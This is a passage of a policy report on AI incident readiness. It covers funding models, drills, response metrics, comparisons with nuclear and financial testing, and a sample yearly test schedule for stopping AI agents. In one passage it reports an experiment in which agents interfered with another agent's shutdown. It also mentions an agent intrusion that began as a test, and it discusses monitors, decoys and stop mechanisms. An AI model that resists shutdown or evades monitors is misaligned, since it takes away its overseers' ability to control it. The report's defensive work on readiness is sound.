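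The conditions were slow because investors want a trigger that nobody can manipulate, and counts of confirmed deaths are hard to dispute. A trigger that pays early also pays more often, so investors would have demanded higher interest. The Bank bought cheaper insurance that was much less useful in an emergency, and it dropped plans for a second bond issue. The bonds might have worked reasonably well for rebuilding afterwards, when a delay of a few weeks matters less.

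### Who should pay for AI readiness?

| Model | Who pays | When the money is available | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-spill plans | Each shipper | Before the spill, as crews and equipment | Regulators approve an unrealistic plan |
| Oil-spill fund | Oil companies, through a tax | Immediately | Legislators let the tax lapse |
| Nuclear fees | Plant owners | Every year | The regulator depends on a few payers |
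| Forecast-based aid | Governments | When a forecast meets the trigger | The disaster does not come |
| Pandemic bonds | Donors pay the interest, investors the losses | After confirmed deaths | The trigger is too late |

A legal duty on companies would come closest to the oil-spill plans. Before testing a model above some level of capability, a developer would have to name someone with the authority to stop the test at any hour, and contract with outside responders who could help anyone harmed. Developers can already hire such firms, as OpenAI did when it used the security company CrowdStrike to check its investigation in July. The duty would make the companies that create the danger pay to control it, and only they can halt the model quickly.

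The usual objection is that fixed costs favour large companies. A $1.5 million post is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a ten-person start-up. Applying the duty only to developers of very capable models would spare most small firms, and the rest could share a contractor, as shippers do. It is harder to stop companies from writing plans that satisfy a regulator but fail in an emergency. An unannounced drill would expose many of these plans and would cost little compared with the post.

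An industry levy would pay for what no single company has reason to provide, such as a shared team of responders and an emergency fund for outsiders. If AI companies had combined sales of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough for a dozen teams of 26. Gekker and colleagues suggest a body through which AI companies would share information about incidents, with membership fees and rules to discourage free-riding. But careless companies can avoid a voluntary fee by staying out, and still benefit if the others stop an attack.

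A levy makes careful companies pay for careless ones. If it were based on sales, it would miss a company that tests dangerous models internally and sells little. Basing it on computing power would match the risk more closely, but monitoring uses computing power too, so the levy would penalise companies for adding safeguards unless it exempted monitoring. Charging companies more after an incident would reward care but also give them a reason to hide incidents. It is probably better to start by charging every company the same rate and billing whoever caused the damage.

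The case for public funding is that some responses benefit everybody and some victims cannot pay. A regional hospital should not need a contract with an AI company to get help removing an agent from its network. Public funding also keeps the officials who decide whether to stop a model independent of the companies they regulate. The objection is that taxpayers would subsidise some of the world's richest companies, which might take more risks if they expected the state to clean up. Recovering the money afterwards, as the oil-spill fund does, largely meets this objection when the developer is known and solvent.

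Companies should therefore pay for their own monitoring and response, and a levy should finance a fund that responders can use before anyone has established who is to blame. The fund should pay when responders have good evidence that an agent is inside somebody's systems, since waiting for a count of victims would repeat the mistake of the pandemic bonds. Public money would still have to cover some cases, such as when a criminal alters an open model and uses it to attack a water company. The developer may be abroad and the criminal unknown, but someone still has to restore the water supply that day.

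## How is readiness kept up and tested?

A response team that a company funded and trained last year may be unable to respond today, even if nobody chose to weaken it. Suppose that stopping an AI agent takes four people: an analyst, an engineer, a manager and somebody at a hosting firm. If 2% of telephone numbers go out of date each month, the chance that all four numbers still work is 92% after one month and 38% after a year. If each person has a deputy, the chance of having a working number for every role after a year rises to 83%.

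| Cause of decay | Example | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts change | The manager who can approve a halt has moved to another team | Monthly calls, deputies, and numbers that ring whoever is on duty |
| Trained staff leave | The only engineer who has used the stop tool resigns | Two trained people for every task, and a drill before anyone new goes on duty |
| Permissions lapse | The password for the emergency account expired in March | A monthly log-in, and a written rule on who inherits each power |
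| Software changes | A new kind of job runs outside the stop mechanism | A test after every relevant change, which blocks the change if the stop fails |
| Quiet periods | Managers drop the night shift after two years without an incident | A minimum level of cover that only the board can lower |

A broken stop mechanism is easy to overlook because engineers constantly change the software around it and rarely use the stop. OpenAI partly allowed for this when it designed Control Room, its system for halting research jobs. According to Raj, OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold a critical safeguard. That leaves fewer places where an update can break the stop, but one faulty update could break it everywhere. Control Room refuses all requests if it goes down, but that would not help if a bug made it approve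 a job that somebody had ordered it to stop. Only regular use of the stop would reveal such a bug. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems that check whether security controls still work.

Readiness is harder to keep up in quiet periods because cutting it can look sensible. NORAD, for example, closed most of its alert sites as the threat from Soviet bombers faded. Regular tests at least give managers results to look at in a year without incidents, and show what a cut would do to response times.

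### From a phone call to a full drill

The table lists five tests, from cheapest to hardest.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Call the contact list | Whether people answer, including at night | Whether they know what to do |
| Plant a test alert | Whether somebody notices, understands and acts | Whether they would act if stopping were expensive |
| Hold a tabletop discussion | Gaps and disagreements in the plan | How quickly anyone would act |
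| Shut down a harmless workload | Whether the stop works, and how fast | Whether it would work on an agent that resists |
| Run an unannounced drill with outside bodies | Whether separate organisations can work together | Whether one good night was luck |

Test calls should include outside organisations, because a warning can sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did. A company can't test every organisation its agents might harm, but it can test its contacts at national cyber agencies.

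Sending a fake alert straight to the on-call engineer tests only the people, while running a harmless program that does something forbidden, such as opening a decoy file, also tests the monitor. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for AI developers. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include placing decoys where only an agent outside its permitted area would find them, and having both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors. The agencies advise using AI for such attacks only where an agent that strays could not harm critical systems, which is sensible because the Hugging Face intrusion also began as a test.

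Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute tabletop exercises in which participants role-play AI failures. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a containment plan before it is deployed, because understanding a failure can take weeks and somebody has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime. An hour's discussion is enough to discover that no such plan exists. But everyone in a tabletop exercise is already in the room, so it gives almost no indication of how long it would take to reach them in a real incident.

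Discussions also work well for exposing confusion about authority, which may be a bigger problem than the technology. Oren Perez studied 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable way to stop the system, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, the gap was legal rather than technical. The exact share depends on how Perez classified the incidents, but a team that tests only its software would miss this kind of failure.

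Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", in which testers tell agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access to other systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to use agents that are working together. In an experiment with 17 models, also described in Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. This controlled experiment does not show that agents would do the same in ordinary use, but it is enough reason not to rely on tests of one agent at a time.

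Testers should also check what continues after an agent is stopped. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that when Control Room stops a job, the program using the model may keep running, although it gets no more output from the model. An agent may also have sent instructions before it stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment that another system goes on to process. In a drill with the invented payments agent, somebody should therefore ask the bank what it received.

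### What should a company measure?

Four measures cover most of the chain from alert to response:

- **Time to acknowledge** runs from the alert until a named person takes responsibility for it. An automatic reply does not count.
- **Time to reach authority** runs from the alert until somebody who may order the response is on the line. If the responder has pre-authorised powers, this is the same as the time to acknowledge.
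- **Time to stop** runs from the order until somebody has confirmed, from outside the stopped system, that the activity has ended.
- **Action rate** is the share of planted alerts that led to the action the plan requires.

Control Room's 35 seconds are only part of the time to stop, which also includes confirming from outside that the activity has ended. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent results for the system under different conditions, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alert was false.

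Average acknowledgement times can hide serious delays. If responders acknowledge nine alerts in three minutes each and the tenth in 200 minutes, the average is about 23 minutes. That is within a 30-minute limit, even though one alert missed the limit by almost three hours. A company should report the slowest times or the share of alerts acknowledged within the limit.

A team that stops everything scores 100% on the action rate, so testers should also plant alerts that look worrying but have an innocent explanation, and count the needless stops.

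### Nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear plants have held regular emergency exercises with local and state governments since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every two years, each plant and the governments around it respond to a simulated accident. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge the plant's staff, and evaluators from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judge the response outside the plant. Participants usually know the date in advance but not the scenario.

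The commission measures the plants' performance in a similar way. Operators have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Over two years of drills and real events, at least 90% of their classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public should be accurate and on time. A plant that scores lower gets extra inspections.

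The most serious finding FEMA can make is a failure that casts doubt on whether the authorities could protect people near the plant. The authorities must normally correct the failure and demonstrate the correction within 120 days. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes that preparedness is inadequate and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it has to decide whether to shut down the reactor. The plant's owner therefore has a strong interest in whether the county's sirens and buses work, even though it doesn't run them.

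No American plant has had a release of radiation large enough to show how much these exercises would help in a real accident. High scores can mean that the exercises are too easy. By 2011 the commission was worried that scenarios had become predictable, usually building up to a large release at a convenient pace, and that responders were learning what to expect. It now requires more varied scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including armed attacks and accidents with little or no release.

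The European Union tests its most important financial firms with simulated attacks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that regulators select must normally undergo a "threat-led" test at least every three years. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least 12 weeks against the firm's live systems. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can halt it, but the staff who defend the systems aren't told.

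If the testers get stuck at the firm's outer defences, the control team can let them in, so that the test still shows how the defenders respond to an intruder. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm has to give its regulator a plan for fixing the problems they found. The regulator certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, but there is no pass mark, probably because firms would then look for lenient testers.

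| | US nuclear exercises | EU threat-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years | Normally every three years |
| Do responders know the date? | Usually | No |
| Who judges? | Federal evaluators | Testers and the firm, under a regulator's supervision |
| What follows a serious failure? | Correction within months, and possibly a shutdown | A repair plan that the regulator follows up |

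AI companies could combine the surprise of the European tests with the deadlines of the nuclear exercises. The European rules are too new to show whether they reduce the damage from real attacks, but secrecy keeps a company from putting its best people on duty for the test, as it could for an announced exercise.

### A pandemic exercise and a missile drill

In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials, for example, doubted that social care could cope if hospitals sent patients home to free up beds.

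The report on Cygnus listed 22 detailed lessons. According to evidence given to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, officials regarded only eight as fully addressed by June 2020, months after COVID-19 reached Britain. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. Cygnus did lead officials to draft emergency legislation, which they used as the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

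Fixing every problem the exercise found would still not have made Britain ready for COVID-19. The exercise assumed an influenza pandemic that was already widespread, so it did little to test whether the country could contain a different virus through mass testing and isolation. But with better management, Britain could have finished acting on the lessons. Nobody faced a deadline like the one for American nuclear plants, and no activity had to stop until the problems were fixed.

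A drill can also cause harm, as one did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill". An officer who said he had believed the attack was real sent a live alert to phones across the state at 8:07 a.m., telling people to seek shelter from an incoming missile. He had to confirm the alert in the software, but no second person had to approve it.

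Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile. The correction did not reach people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, largely because the agency had no message ready for cancelling a false alarm. The governor knew by 8:09 but did not post the news on Twitter until 8:24, and later said he had not known his login details. Afterwards, the agency began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message.

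Hawaii's unannounced drill revealed that one person could frighten a whole state by mistake and that nobody could quickly undo it. A drill with better precautions would have exposed both problems without the panic, so the incident doesn't show that unannounced drills are too dangerous. Testers should use a separate channel that cannot reach the public, avoid wording that contradicts itself, and have a control team on hand that can end the drill at once. They should also rehearse calling off a response. An AI company that mistakenly tells 100 customers that its agent is inside their systems, for example, needs a correction ready to send.

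### AI exercises since 2024

The US government held its first AI security exercise with industry in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept the scenario secret, as is usual for such events. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise focused on how government and companies would share information. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise. It held that exercise in September 2024 and published the playbook in January 2025.

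The most informative public findings come from tabletop exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second round added a rival model with similar abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download.

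The officials had no agreed threshold for when the attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of FlowGPT, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second round, they lost whatever leverage they had over the developer. Participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical experts and an idea of which critical services were most exposed.

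These findings are useful for writing plans, but they are weak evidence of how quickly the three governments would act. All three groups played the same scenario, and the organisers did not measure response times. A real cabinet might also be more reluctant to act against a company it had funded than officials playing a role for an afternoon.

In *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used a scenario closer to the Hugging Face intrusion. Participants played US agencies that received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference then made it harder to tell an accident from an attack. RAND is running a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

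AI companies also hold exercises, but they have said little about the results. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at leading companies have been preparing for "the day after" a major AI disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says the scenarios include failures of power, water and financial services, and one concern is how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Planning for the political aftermath is reasonable but does not help anyone stop the disaster.

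All of these exercises were discussions or role-plays, so they could show who was unsure of their authority, but not whether anybody could find the right engineer at 3 a.m. or whether the stop mechanism worked. The October practices from the three US agencies go further. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend drills, severity scores and independent outside auditors. They also advise companies to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. The practices are voluntary. In California, an executive order of 18 September 2026 asked experts to recommend emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI, with continuing independent checks that they work.

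The broadest comparison of governments is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report assessed 24 countries using public documents dated up to the end of August.

| Arrangement | Countries where it was relatively stable | Does the country need to have held or joined an exercise? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 of 24 | No |
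| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% | No, if it has handled a real incident |
| Sharing warnings and exercising across borders | 7 of 24 | Yes, a multinational one with an AI scenario |

More countries seem able to monitor AI dangers than to respond to them, but the standards for monitoring and response differ. A country could qualify for monitoring by making a body responsible for it, publishing a risk report and issuing warnings, none of which requires watching AI systems directly. To qualify for incident response, a country needed an emergency plan, a record of using or rehearsing the plan, and some evidence of coordination, recovery or improvement. The researchers also recorded "no" when they found no public evidence, so they would have missed secret exercises. Still, the results show that published AI emergency planning is far from universal, even in a group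 that includes most of the world's largest economies.

### A year of tests

The schedule below is for the monitoring team of an AI company that tests powerful agents. The pass marks are examples, and a company should base its own on how much time it would have before an agent could do serious damage.

| When | Test | Pass mark | If the team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Plant one dangerous alert and one harmless one, at random hours | Each quarter, the right action within 30 minutes on at least 12 of 13 dangerous alerts, and at most three needless pauses | Find out why within a week, and plant twice as many alerts next quarter |
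| Every month | Call every contact, inside and outside the company | Somebody with the right authority answers for every post within ten minutes | Correct the list that day and call again within a week |
| After every change to the stop mechanism, and at least monthly | Stop a harmless job | No model output after 60 seconds, and no working credentials | Undo the change, and start no high-risk tests until the stop works |
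| February | Tabletop: an agent has entered another company's network | Within 15 minutes, the team agrees who decides, whom to warn and who may approve a restart | Executives settle the disputed points in writing within 30 days |
| May | Shut down 50 harmless agents that are working together | All stop within ten minutes, and no instructions remain in other systems | Pause tests that use several agents until a repeat succeeds |
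| August | Switch off a monitor without notice on a Sunday night | Staff notice within ten minutes and pause the tests it covers within 30 | Make those tests pause automatically when the monitor fails |
| November | Unannounced drill with a hosting firm, a company playing the victim and a government agency | Agents stop within 30 minutes of the alert, and the victim hears within two hours | Repeat the failed part within 120 days, and test no stronger models before then |
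| December | Review every problem that the tests found | No serious problem has stayed open for more than 90 days | The board decides in writing whether high-risk tests may continue |

The weekly alerts give the best evidence because there are many of them. A team that acts correctly on 95% of dangerous alerts would reach the mark of 12 out of 13 in about 86% of quarters, while a team that acts correctly on 70% would reach it in about 6%. Even a good team will occasionally fail, so the first consequence of failure is an inquiry and more tests. Punishing individuals for one missed alert would encourage them to look for signs that an alert is planted and to handle those alerts more carefully than the rest.

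A failed stop mechanism has worse consequences because even alert staff can't make up for it. During the August test, the control team should run a second monitor that the staff can't see, so that the company never loses monitoring. The November drill needs at least one person in each outside organisation who knows it is a drill and can prevent a call to the police.

Somebody outside the research division should run the programme, and an outside auditor should observe at least the May and November tests. The head of research has a reason to prefer easy scenarios, since a failed test can pause the division's work. The company could publish its pass rates and the number of overdue repairs without describing the weaknesses. Those descriptions would help an attacker and might end up in the next model's training data.

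Engineers sometimes report fixing a problem when they have only written a new procedure. A problem should therefore stay open until the team passes the part of the test it failed. If one of the 50 agents keeps running in the May test, the company should shut down another 50 before it marks the problem as fixed.
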